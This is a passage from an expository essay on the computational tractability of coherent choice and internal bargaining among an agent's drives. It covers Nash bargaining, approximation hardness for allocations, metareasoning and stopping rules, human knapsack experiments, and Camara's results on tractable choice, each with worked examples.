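In other markets, prices never settle. Herbert Scarf constructed one with three traders in a ring, where each trader owns one good and wants equal amounts of that good and the next trader's. At equilibrium, all three prices are equal, and each trader swaps half of its good for half of the next one. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025) describes how the prices circle this equilibrium forever under continuous tâtonnement, and spiral away from it if they change in steps.

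More sophisticated rules do converge, but they need more information. One kind uses the demand for every good and how that demand would respond to a change in each price. For sixty goods, that means about 3,600 rates of change. Simon and Saari (1978) showed in *Effective Price Mechanisms* that no rule can always converge with substantially less information.

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis studied methods that set prices in rounds, based on earlier prices and the shortages and surpluses they led to. They proved that for any such method, there are markets in which bringing all shortages below a given percentage of supply takes more than polynomially many rounds, even if the method does extra calculation between rounds.

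These are worst cases, and ordinary markets may be much easier. Goktas and colleagues developed a version of tâtonnement that makes a trial price change, measures demand at the new prices, and uses that demand to choose the actual change. It converged in Scarf's market and in simulated markets with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, including Leontief markets. It is guaranteed to converge quickly only if demand doesn't change too abruptly along the path the prices take, which is hard to check in advance.

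### Bargaining without prices

Drives that report their preferences honestly don't need a market. John Nash proposed a formula in 1950 that chooses an outcome directly. It starts from a disagreement point, which gives the utility dᵢ that each party gets if they fail to agree. For drives, this is the status quo. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below that point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the highest product of gains,

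(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ).

Nash proved that if the set of possible utilities is convex, only this solution satisfies four conditions:

- It is Pareto optimal.
- Changing the zero or unit of a party's utility scale makes no difference to the outcome.
- Parties in symmetrical positions gain equally.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't affect what they choose.

The condition about scales is particularly useful for drives, because their units of utility are arbitrary.

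In the twelve-week plan, suppose rest gets x weekend days and company gets everything else. Compared with the status quo, rest gains 3x − 48 and company gains 36 − 2x. The product of the two gains is zero at 16 and 18 days and highest at 17, where rest gains 3 and company gains 2. At the market equilibrium of 18 days, rest gains 6 and company gains nothing.

The solution also gives the drives the weights they need to act as a single utility maximiser. Each drive's weight is 1 divided by its gain, so here rest has a weight of 1/3 and company has a weight of 1/2. With these weights, a weekend day is worth 1 to both drives, but an evening is worth more to company, so company gets all the evenings.

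An agent can compute the solution for divisible goods by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is again a convex program. In 2012 Vijay Vazirani gave a polynomial-time method for linear utilities when the disagreement point comes from what each party already holds. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) point out in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* that maximising the product of utilities remains a convex program for any concave utilities. These include utilities with diminishing returns, and some for which equilibrium prices are PPAD-hard to find.

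PPAD-hardness is less of an obstacle to an agent's drives than to traders in a real market, because the agent can compute an allocation and adopt it without finding prices that would lead separate traders to it. Even Leontief complements, which are goods needed in fixed proportions, are manageable, because half of every ingredient is worth half as much as the full amount. The convex program fails when a drive needs a whole set of things and gets nothing from half of them.

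### Three solutions for indivisible items

The Nash solution is one of three common ways to choose among allocations. The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the drives' utilities, and the egalitarian solution maximises the lowest. Suppose that two drives hold nothing yet and have to divide four blocks of time that they can't split:

| Drive | Saturday | Sunday | Monday evening | Friday evening |
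|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each solution divides them differently:

| Solution | Rest gets | Company gets | Utilities | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Saturday, Sunday, Monday | Friday | 17 and 3 | 20 | 51 |
| Nash | Saturday, Monday | Sunday, Friday | 12 and 6 | 18 | 72 |
| Egalitarian | Saturday | Sunday, Monday, Friday | 9 and 7 | 16 | 63 |

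Finding the utilitarian solution takes four comparisons, one for each block. For the other two solutions, the best place for each block depends on where the others go, and the obvious method is to check all sixteen divisions. With sixty blocks, the utilitarian solution takes sixty comparisons, while the obvious method for the other two has to check 2⁶⁰ divisions. For a few drives with modest scores, a table of reachable utilities again saves most of this work.

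When two drives have identical additive values, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both divide the blocks as equally as possible. Finding such a division is at least as hard as the equal-split problem, so both solutions are NP-hard to compute even in this case. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) reports that the egalitarian solution is also NP-hard to compute for lexicographic values, although testing Pareto optimality is easy for them.

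The utilitarian solution takes little computation, but both it and the egalitarian solution require an exchange rate between the drives' utilities. If company's scores were all doubled, both solutions would switch to the Nash division, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Side payments can make the Nash solution just as easy to compute. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that if the drives value a currency at a steady rate and have enough of it, they should maximise the total and split the surplus equally. Rest would take the three blocks it gets in the utilitarian solution, worth 17, and pay company 7, leaving each with 10. The egalitarian solution would be the same.

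Without a currency, fast methods can guarantee only part of the best result. The next table gives the best known guarantees for n drives and m items, assuming the drives start with no items. For the Nash solution, the shares are fractions of the best geometric mean of the drives' utilities. The geometric mean of utilities of 12 and 6, for example, is √72.

| Solution | Additive values | Diminishing marginal values | Any complements |
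|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | Slightly over 63% | About 1/√m |
| Nash | Slightly over 69% | 28% | No fixed share |
| Egalitarian | About 1/√n | About 1/√n | No fixed share |

For additive values, the guarantee for the Nash solution stood at 1/e¹ᐟᵉ, or about 69%, for more than eight years. *A Better-than-e¹ᐟᵉ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) raised it by around 10⁻⁸⁰. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee more than about 93.5%. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowers this limit to 92.9%, assuming the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim about the difficulty of satisfying many simple constraints at once. With diminishing marginal values, the limit is about 63%.

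The egalitarian solution is harder to approximate because it is judged by the worst-served drive alone. Even for additive values, guaranteeing that drive more than half the best possible minimum is NP-hard. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) achieves the 1/√n guarantee, up to a constant factor, for all subadditive values. It also proves that for XOS values, no method that asks polynomially many questions can do much better. For additive and submodular values, other methods do better when there are not too many items per drive.

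One drive with complements is enough to rule out any fixed approximation guarantee for the Nash solution. In *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations*, Bebchuk (2025) considers a drive whose utility multiplies by an enormous factor with each complete set of three items it gets. Every other drive needs at least one of two particular items, and each of those items belongs to one of the sets. The first drive should therefore get as many complete sets as possible while leaving every other drive an item it needs. Missing even one set reduces the result by more than any given guarantee allows, so an approximate method would have to find the maximum number of sets, which is NP-hard.

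Prices don't avoid these limits. *On-Line Algorithms for Market Equilibria* reports that Deng, Papadimitriou and Safra showed that finding an equilibrium with indivisible goods and linear utilities is NP-hard, even for two traders. Getting within a third of an equilibrium is also NP-hard in general.

### What an approximate answer is worth

An agent might settle for an approximate solution, but how much this helps depends on which condition it relaxes. In a market, it could give every drive its best affordable bundle but let demand differ slightly from supply. Earlier hardness results covered only extremely small differences. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, proved that the problem stays PPAD-complete for any fixed error below 1/11 of the supply, even with fixed budgets and values that fall in steps. The proof uses markets in which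 low and high prices stand for 0 and 1, and small groups of buyers act as logic gates. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), by the same four researchers, raised the limit to 1/9. If there are 24 weekend days to divide, the problem can therefore be hard even when the drives may claim 26 in total.

Allowing drives to get less than their best affordable bundle helps more. Garg and colleagues proved that for any concave utilities, the division with the highest product of utilities has prices at which supply equals demand and every drive gets at least half the utility of its best affordable bundle. Guaranteeing close to 100% may be intractable, but the evidence depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which holds that some PPAD problems remain hard even if a solution may violate a small fraction of the constraints. Deligkas and colleagues showed that if the conjecture is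 true, guaranteeing some fixed percentage below 100% is already intractable. Conversely, proving such a limit for a broad class of markets would prove the conjecture. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar conditional result for markets where each buyer needs one item and buys chances of getting it.

Drives that can use the bargaining formula don't need that conjecture resolved, because the division with the highest product is already Pareto optimal. Its only shortcoming is that it isn't a market equilibrium.

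With indivisible items, the guarantees are less useful to an agent that already has a status quo. Suppose the two drives start with the egalitarian division of the four blocks, worth 9 and 7. The geometric mean of those utilities is already about 94% of the highest possible, so a method that guarantees 69% might return a worse division. Even an exact method would fail, because the division with the highest product would leave company one unit of utility worse off, and company would veto it.

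Measuring gains from the status quo avoids the veto but removes the guarantee. In the earlier example with blocks of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 hours, the two drives could both gain only if the hours were divided equally. A method that guaranteed even a millionth of the best product of gains would have to find that division, so it could solve the equal-split problem in general. As before, this matters little in practice for two drives. With many drives, the blocks must be divided into many equal groups, which is NP-hard even when the numbers are small.

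Lotteries again remove the difficulty if values are additive. The agent can then find the egalitarian solution with a linear program and the Nash solution with a convex program. Lotteries can also provide a rough guarantee when items are complements. If n drives draw lots for the whole set of items, each expects 1/n of the most it could get.

But a drive that already has more than that would refuse to take part. In the earlier play example, the rest drive accepts only lotteries that always leave it a slot each evening. Any method that reliably secured even a small part of the other drive's possible gain would therefore also decide whether the play can go ahead, which is NP-hard.

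## Bargaining when thinking is costly

An hour spent rearranging the week can't be spent on rest, paid work or company. The drives may therefore be better off not looking for an improvement, even if they could find one.

### When to stop looking

A performance profile gives the quality of the best solution found so far as a function of computing time. Profiles suit methods that always have an answer available, which Dean and Boddy called anytime algorithms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988).

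Write f(t) for the expected value of the best plan after t units of computing, and c for the price of each unit. The agent wants to maximise

f(t) − ct.

One more unit of thinking has an expected gain of f(t + 1) − f(t) and uses resources worth c. If each unit adds less than the one before, the agent should continue while the expected gain is greater than c and stop once it is not.

Suppose the best possible timetable would free up 16 hours over the next three months, shared among all the drives, and each hour of planning finds half of whatever gain is left. If an hour of planning costs an hour of free time, the results are:

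| Hours of planning | Hours freed | Net gain | Hours still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The fourth hour of planning frees exactly one more hour, so the person might as well stop after three. They then miss a timetable with two more free hours. That timetable would still be a Pareto improvement, because the definition doesn't include the time spent searching, but looking for it isn't worthwhile. If planning is so tiring that each hour of it uses up three hours of free time, the person should stop after two hours, even though a timetable with four more free hours exists.

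The rule can fail if returns don't diminish. Suppose a person knows that exactly one of the 1,200 possible swaps in their timetable would save eight hours, but has no idea which. Checking each swap takes a minute, so finding the right one would take ten hours on average. The search isn't worth starting, even though the person is certain the improvement exists.

But if they have already ruled out 300 of the swaps, the rest of the search takes seven and a half hours on average and is worth finishing. Someone who followed the stopping rule would give up here, because another minute of search has a 1 in 900 chance of saving eight hours, which is a saving of only about half a minute on average. To avoid this mistake, they have to consider the gain from longer stretches of search as well as from the next step.

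*Anytime coalition structure generation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) tested three methods of searching for the best coalition structure on random cases with six to ten agents. The methods made most of their progress early, with diminishing returns later. However, progress sometimes jumped when a method finished one class of structures and began the next, so an agent that stopped when progress first slowed could have missed a large gain.

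Agents also seldom know their performance profiles exactly. When the rate of improvement is uncertain, an agent can do better by monitoring its progress, as Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) showed in *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving*. It can compare that progress with past searches stored in a tree, an approach that Larson and Sandholm (2000) introduced in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*. Each level of the tree is one more step of computing, and each branch shows how often earlier searches went from one solution quality to another. The tree can give different forecasts for two plans that are both worth 12 after two hours if one was already worth 12 after the first hour and the other was worth only 4.

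### How the price of thinking changes coalitions

If planning took no time or computation, all the drives would do best to plan together. Sandholm and Lesser (1997), in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, studied agents that have to pay for computation. Each coalition balances the quality of its plan against the cost of computing it, so its value depends on the price of computation and on its performance profile, which describes how the plan improves with more computation.

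As an illustration, suppose that no drive can gain by planning alone. Any two drives can find a trade worth 8 in an hour, and all three together can find one worth 13.5 in three hours. After subtracting the cost of computing, the values are:

| Price per hour | All three together | Two together, one alone | Best structure | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 7.5 | All three together | Yes |
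| 2 | 7.5 | 6 | All three together | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | Two together | No |
| 9 | −13.5 | −1 | All separate | Yes |

When the price of thinking is 0.5, each drive can receive 4, and no pair can do better by leaving. At a price of 2, the three drives have only 7.5 to share, so at least one pair must receive 5 or less between them. That pair would gain by breaking away, because any pair can get 6 on its own. At a price of 4, a trade worth 8 is a better choice than one worth 13.5, because the larger trade takes too long to find. At a price of 9, no trade is worth looking for.

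Stability matters little if the drives are honest and keep their agreements, but the scarcity of computation still affects which of them should plan together.

Sandholm and Lesser tested their theory on vehicle routing, using real data from five dispatch centres. Each centre had to make its deliveries at the lowest cost. Centres could save money by pooling their deliveries and vehicles, but this gave them a larger routing problem to solve. Vehicle routing is NP-complete, and these cases were too large for the computers of the time to solve exactly.

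The best coalition structure and its stability depended heavily on the price of computation and on how quickly the centres' methods improved their routes. For one group of three centres, it was best to plan jointly when computation was cheap and separately when it was expensive. When all five centres took part, the best structure paired two of them and left the other three to plan alone. A larger group had more possible savings, but they didn't always justify the extra computation needed to find them.

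These results come from a simplified model. Larson and Sandholm point out that it assumes agents know exactly how well their methods will perform and can buy as much computation as they like. It also covers only the outcome, not how each agent decides what to compute.

### Choosing what to think about

An agent that bargains for itself may choose what to compute partly to get a better deal. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* describes two delivery companies that can either plan their own routes or pool their vehicles and follow a joint plan. Before a deadline, each company can divide a limited number of computing steps among its own routes, the other company's routes, and the joint plan. Neither sees the other's results.

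At the deadline, one company offers the other a fixed payment to join its plan, and the other either accepts or refuses. If it refuses, each uses the plan it has made for itself. The value of a company's own plan is its fallback value, and the company won't accept a lower offer.

In a deliberation equilibrium, each party chooses both what to compute and how to bargain, and no party can do better by changing its own strategy alone. *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2004) applies the idea to agents that must work out their own preferences before deciding what to report.

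If the companies know in advance which of them will make the offer, the company receiving it should work only on its own routes. This raises its fallback value, and therefore the lowest offer it will accept. If the companies also know the deadline and how well their methods will perform, the company making the offer should spend all its time on either its own routes or the joint plan.

Suppose each company has time to make either its own plan, worth 6, or a joint plan, worth 13. The receiving company makes its own plan. The proposing company makes the joint plan, offers the other company 6 and keeps 7, which is 1 more than it could get alone. If the joint plan were worth 11, the proposing company would keep only 5, so it would plan its own routes and the companies wouldn't pool.

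When the joint plan is worth 13, nobody uses the receiving company's own plan, so all the computing that company did only gets it a better offer. Honest drives can avoid this waste by working on different parts of the joint plan and sharing what they find. They may then reach a plan worth more than 13 in the same time.

If the results of computing are uncertain, the proposing company may even work on the other company's routes to estimate the lowest offer it would accept. Drives that report truthfully don't need this estimate, because each can report the lowest offer it would accept. If neither company knows who will make the offer, in some cases the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random what to compute. Each company's best choice then depends on the other's, so if one company's choice were predictable, the other would have a reason to change its own.

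Agents can also start bargaining before they finish computing their plans, as in Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (2002). An offer or a refusal can then reveal something about what an agent has computed so far.

These strategic uses of computation disappear if drives are honest and don't hold out for a larger share. The drives don't need to protect a bargaining position, guess one another's fallback values or hide what they are working on. But they still have limited computing time and must decide which problems to spend it on.

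### Thinking about how much to think

Deciding what to compute is itself a computation, which computer scientists call metareasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that metareasoning can be computationally hard even in simple settings.

Their first example is a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. It has default routes in each city and can save money by computing better ones overnight. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city. The extra hour changes the whole plan because much of the third city's saving comes in the sixth hour.

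Conitzer and Sandholm show that dividing computing time among problems in this way is NP-complete, even if the agent can predict every performance profile perfectly. In their proof, each problem needs some set-up time before it yields anything, and then gives steady gains up to a limit. The agent has to choose which problems to spend set-up time on, which is a form of the knapsack problem.

If returns always diminish, the agent can quickly work out how to divide its thinking time by giving each hour to whichever problem will gain most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm note that returns usually diminish overall, but not at every step. Many methods have a set-up phase, and a method that gets stuck can start improving again after it switches to a different kind of change. A person might likewise start making progress again by switching from single transfers of time to swaps.

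The proof shows only that the problem is hard when the numbers are very long, as with two drives with additive values. An agent that knows all the profiles and has a hundred hours to divide among sixty problems could use a table to find the best division in about 600,000 steps. The choice is harder when the agent is uncertain what each computation will reveal.

Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate this with a robot that can dig for metal at one of three sites, or not dig at all:

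| Option | Value if successful | Chance of success before testing | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Silver | 3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Copper | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Not digging | 1 | Certain | None |

Digging at a site without metal is worth 0. The tests for silver and copper are always right, but the test for gold is occasionally wrong. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If there is silver, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. If there isn't, it should test for copper, which is more likely than gold to be worth digging for. This plan raises the robot's expected value from 1.5 to about 2.28.

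With many options, choosing just the first test is NP-hard, even if each option has at most one test and every test ends with a value of −1 or 1. An agent that uses tests to work out what situation it is in can face a harder problem, which Conitzer and Sandholm prove is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP.

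An agent could calculate whether metareasoning is worth the computation it takes, but that calculation would take computation too, as would deciding whether to do it. To end this regress, the agent has to follow some rule without first working out whether the rule is worth following. For instance, a person might plan for an hour each month and then stop.

A designer can supply such a rule in advance, as can natural selection or long experience. Under a standard called bounded optimality, the best program for an agent is the one that performs best on the machine that runs it, counting the time it spends deciding what to do. The program has to do well across the situations the agent is likely to face, but it needn't find the best amount of computing in each one.

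Any simple rule will sometimes end the drives' search too early. An undiscovered trade may therefore be one that was not worth finding, or one that a better-planned search would have found. The agent often can't tell which without doing some of the computing it has decided to avoid.

### How people handle hard choices

Researchers have tested how people cope with computationally hard problems, but the experimenter usually gives participants a single aim. The results therefore measure how well people search for solutions, leaving untested how well a person's drives trade with each other.

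In the knapsack task, a common test, participants see items, each with a value and a weight, and try to choose the most valuable selection within a weight limit. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) point out in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that even ten goods allow 1,024 selections, and that a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 products.

They also estimate that a person might need up to 102,247,563 comparisons to rank the 1,024 selections, but that figure is the number of ways to rank ten things if ties are allowed. Comparing every pair of selections would take 523,776 comparisons, and finding the best one takes at most 1,023. A computer could do this easily, but it would still take a person a long time.

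Knapsack problems of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose someone can choose among three projects:

| Project | Hours needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

A greedy method picks the project with the highest value per hour, then the next best that fits. With eleven hours, it picks A and B for a total of 16, which is the best possible. With ten hours, it picks A and has no room for anything else, so the total is 9, when B and C together would have been worth 14.

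One measure of difficulty is how many items a person must choose correctly before the greedy method can find the rest of the best selection. In this example, that number is zero with eleven hours and one with ten. In an experiment published in 2016, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts found that people did worse on knapsack problems that were harder by this kind of measure.

Only a minority of participants found the best selection. Those who did often found it quickly but didn't seem to realise that they had. This is understandable, since there may be no short proof that a selection is the best. People can search too much as well as too little, since participants also kept working well after more effort had stopped bringing gains.

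*Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reviews two decades of such research. Complexity theory was developed for computers, but people's effort and performance also appear to follow its predictions about which cases of a problem are harder than others. The theory can't establish for certain which types of problem are hardest.

However, people don't seem to decide in advance how much effort a hard choice deserves. Early brain signals don't correlate with measures of difficulty that can be calculated beforehand. People may find out how hard a problem is only by working on it, just as an agent with an uncertain performance profile must monitor its progress. If so, they can't apply the stopping rule accurately at the outset.

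Bossaerts also finds that people approach hard problems in very different ways, so they could gain a lot from incentives to share information. Some kinds of market seem very effective at providing these incentives. In a 2009 experiment, Debrah Meloso, Jernej Copic and Bossaerts compared a market with a patent system as ways to reward people for solving knapsack problems. The patent system rewarded whoever found the solution first, so participants had good reason to keep their ideas to themselves.

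In the market, participants held shares in the individual items and could trade them anonymously. Someone who thought an item belonged in the best selection could profit by buying its shares before others reached the same conclusion. Buying the shares raised their price, which gave everyone else a clue that the item might belong. The market performed better than the patent system.

Honest drives wouldn't need a financial reason to share what they find. But the market also benefited from many people searching in different ways. If a person's drives all rely on the same memory and habits of thought, they may keep missing the same trades, and the person might learn more by asking friends how they arrange their weeks.

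## Whether coherent choice is itself tractable

Wentworth and Lorell's contracting argument links expected-utility coherence with efficiency, which here means that no mutually beneficial trade among an agent's drives is left undiscovered. But an agent can have either property without the other, and coherence can take far less computation than efficiency.

### Coherence without search

The way to be coherent that takes the least computation is to obey one simple drive in everything. If the person with the twelve-week plan always follows the drive for rest, all the weekend days and evenings go to rest. Rest's utility rises from 48 to 96, and company's falls from 36 to 0. Every choice fits one utility function, so the person satisfies all four axioms without looking for a trade.

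This outcome is at least Pareto optimal, but a coherent agent can also miss changes that would benefit every drive. For example, an agent that gives its present timetable a utility of 1 and every other timetable 0 satisfies the axioms with almost no computation, but it rejects every change that would benefit its drives. Petersen's agents, by contrast, never pass up a sure gain they can foresee, but they leave some options unranked.

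Bossaerts and colleagues doubt that people can satisfy even the completeness axiom, because ranking all the options would often take more comparisons than the brain has neurons. But an agent doesn't have to make the comparisons in advance. If it gives each of ten goods a score, it can compare any two of the 1,024 possible selections by adding up the scores of the goods in each. Finding the best selection within a budget is harder, because it is the knapsack problem. An agent can therefore have complete preferences that are easy to state and still be unable to act on them when there are many options.

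### Making many decisions at once

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asked which utility functions an agent can maximise when it faces many decisions. Each decision offers a short list of lotteries. A lottery pays between 0 and 1, depending on an uncertain state of the world, such as the weather, that may affect several decisions at once. The agent can combine any option in one decision with any option in the others, which makes the set of decisions a "product menu". Sixty decisions with two options each take 120 entries to describe, but they allow 2⁶⁰ combinations.

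A choice rule specifies what the agent would choose from every menu it might face. The menus must include all product menus and every choice between two lotteries. The rule is coherent if it always maximises the expected value of one continuous utility function, u(x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the payoff from decision i. It is tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm can carry it out.

People often cope with linked decisions by choice bracketing, which means making them separately, or in small groups, instead of all together. A well-known example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, works like this with smaller sums:

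| Decision | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| About a gain | Gain £24 | 1/4 chance of gaining £100 |
| About a loss | Lose £75 | 3/4 chance of losing £100 |

Many people take the safe gain and gamble on the loss. Together, these choices give them a 1/4 chance of gaining £24 and a 3/4 chance of losing £76. The opposite choices would give them a 1/4 chance of gaining £25 and a 3/4 chance of losing £75, which is £1 better at the same odds.

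Someone who makes the worse pair of choices can still satisfy every axiom if money from each decision counts as a different good, which the axioms allow. According to Camara, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in 2009 that people who bracket narrowly will choose an inferior combination from some menu, unless their aversion to risk stays the same however rich they are. Many people in their experiments chose an inferior combination.

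### Which utility functions an agent can maximise

Narrow bracketing, which means making each decision entirely by itself, costs nothing if the utility function is additively separable:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Sixty decisions with two options each then take sixty comparisons. Camara proved that, unless P equals NP, no other symmetric utility function is tractable to maximise. A symmetric function treats the decisions as interchangeable. An investor who cares only about total income has a symmetric utility function, because it makes no difference which asset the money came from. If such an investor's choices are both coherent and tractable, utility must rise in a straight line with total income, so the investor can't be averse to risk.

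Packing for a walk illustrates a simple case of the proof. A hiker has three pockets, each with room for one item, and will meet one of four equally likely emergencies. The first pocket can hold a torch or a whistle, the second a map or a blanket, and the third a rope or a radio.

| Emergency | Either of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Lost after dark | Torch or map |
| Stuck in a gully | Whistle or rope |
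| Injured | Blanket or radio |
| Lost in fog | Whistle or map |

Each item acts as a lottery that pays 1 in the emergencies it deals with and 0 in the others. A second remedy adds nothing to the first, so the hiker's utility is the highest of the three payoffs. Expected utility is therefore the share of emergencies the hiker can deal with. The whistle, map and radio cover all four emergencies, while no selection that includes the torch covers more than three.

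With many pockets, this becomes MAX 2-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many "this or that" conditions on a list as possible. Checking whether all of them can be satisfied is easy, but finding the largest number that can be satisfied together is NP-hard. A tractable rule that maximised this utility function on every product menu could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

Other utility functions need more elaborate menus. If utility is the square of the total payoff, having both remedies for an emergency is worth more than having one, so the hiker may pack both and leave other emergencies uncovered. Camara splits each emergency into three equally likely versions and adjusts each item's payoff in each version. Expected utility in an emergency is then 14/9 if the hiker has one or both remedies and 2/3 if the hiker has neither, so the best selection again covers the most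 emergencies.

A similar construction works for every symmetric function that isn't additively separable. Such a function always has two payoffs, a and b, for which

u(a, a, …) + u(b, b, …) ≠ u(a, b, …) + u(b, a, …)

when the payoffs from all other decisions stay fixed. This difference lets Camara build menus that encode either MAX 2-SAT or the equally hard problem of satisfying as few conditions as possible.

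These menus are difficult because the payoffs are risky. If every payoff were certain and more were always better, the agent could take the largest payoff in each decision. The lotteries discussed earlier made trades easier to find because the drives could set the odds themselves, but here the odds are given, and the agent has to work out which payoffs will occur together.

### When only some decisions affect one another

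Where people live affects how much they need a winter coat or sunscreen, but within a given city, whether they should buy one may not depend on whether they buy the other. Suppose someone is choosing among five cities and deciding whether to make each of thirty purchases, which gives about 5.4 billion possible plans. If the purchases don't affect each other once the city is fixed, the person can decide on them one at a time for each city, which takes 150 comparisons, and then choose the best of the five resulting plans.

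Camara calls methods of this kind dynamic choice bracketing. The agent makes each decision conditional on a few it hasn't made yet, and carries the conditional plan forward. These methods save work only if each decision depends on few unmade ones.

Camara measures how closely decisions depend on one another by drawing a network of them. Two decisions are linked unless the utility function can be written as the sum of two parts, one that doesn't depend on the first decision and one that doesn't depend on the second. The network's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points, all linked to one another, that can be obtained by deleting decisions and merging linked ones into single points. It is 1 if there are no links, 2 in the example of the cities, and n if all n decisions are linked to one another. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows at most in proportion to log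 n.

Camara proved that a coherent, tractable rule must have a Hadwiger-separable utility function. The proof assumes the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, solving 3SAT takes exponential time, even with a polynomial-length note prepared in advance for each problem size. The logarithm in the separability condition reflects how many decisions an agent can handle by trying every combination. With a thousand yes-or-no decisions, the agent can handle separate groups of about ten, since ten decisions have only 1,024 combinations.

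Camara also states a converse, that dynamic bracketing can tractably maximise any Hadwiger-separable utility function on product menus. This seems too strong. Suppose the decisions form a grid, with each linked only to its immediate neighbours. The Hadwiger number is at most four however large the grid is, as it is for any network that can be drawn without crossing links. Yet finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions on a large grid is NP-hard in general. Dynamic bracketing is more dependable for networks that are nearly trees, like that of the cities and purchases. The theorem that tractable coherence requires Hadwiger separability doesn't rely on the converse.

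### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent that can't maximise its real objective might still do reasonably well by it. Camara proved that, for many objectives, a choice rule can have any two of these properties but not all three: coherence, tractability, and a guarantee of some fixed share of the best possible result, however many decisions there are. The proof relies on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve 3SAT, even with extra information prepared in advance for each input size.

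Suppose a person's weeks come in a hundred equally likely kinds, and h free hours in a week are worth √h. The person has 98 decisions to make, each between a specific arrangement and a general one. Each specific arrangement frees an hour in a different kind of week. Every general arrangement frees an hour in each of the two remaining kinds.

| Choices | Free hours | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
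| All general | 98 in two kinds of week, none in the others | 0.198 |
| All specific | 1 in 98 kinds of week, none in the others | 0.98 |
| One general, the rest specific | 1 in 99 kinds of week, none in the other | 0.99 |

Each general arrangement, considered alone, is twice as likely to free an hour as the specific one. An agent that brackets narrowly therefore always picks the general arrangement and gets a fifth of the best possible value. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 kinds of week, it would get about a fiftieth.

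Every coherent, tractable rule has this weakness. Its utility function must be Hadwiger separable, so the network of decisions has relatively few links. Camara shows that such a network always contains a large group of decisions with no links between them. The rule brackets narrowly within that group, and it chooses badly from a menu much like this one. As the number of decisions grows, the rule's guaranteed share of the best result falls to zero.

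A greedy rule avoids the trap. It makes the decisions in order, each based on the earlier ones and on the assumption that later ones will add nothing. In the example, it first picks a general arrangement, because an hour in two kinds of week is better than an hour in one. A second general arrangement would add only about 0.008, since those weeks already have a free hour, while a specific one adds 0.01. The rule therefore picks specific arrangements from then on and reaches the best result.

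Camara proved that the greedy rule guarantees at least half of the best result if the objective never falls as payoffs rise and has diminishing returns. The rule breaks the continuity axiom because earlier decisions take absolute priority over later ones.

Dropping that one axiom doesn't remove the conflict between coherence and good results. An agent could run both a bracketing rule and the greedy rule, and take whichever result scores higher on its objective. It would never do worse than the bracketing rule and would still get at least half of the best result. But its choices would no longer fit a single ranking of the options, because which rule scores higher depends on the menu. When only the highest payoff counts, as for the hiker, a rule that chooses partly at random guarantees about 63% of the best result.

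### From many decisions to many drives

Camara's results concern utilities that add up across decisions, whereas the contracting argument leads to a utility that adds up across drives. A weighted sum w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ is additive across drives whatever U₁ and U₂ are, but maximising it can still be intractable. The hiker has only one drive, so the difficulty can arise without internal conflict.

If every drive has additive values, however, the weighted sum is also separable across items, and allocating sixty blocks of time is a product menu of sixty separate decisions. With vetoes it is no longer a product menu, because whether the drive for company would veto losing a weekend day depends on what it gets in return.

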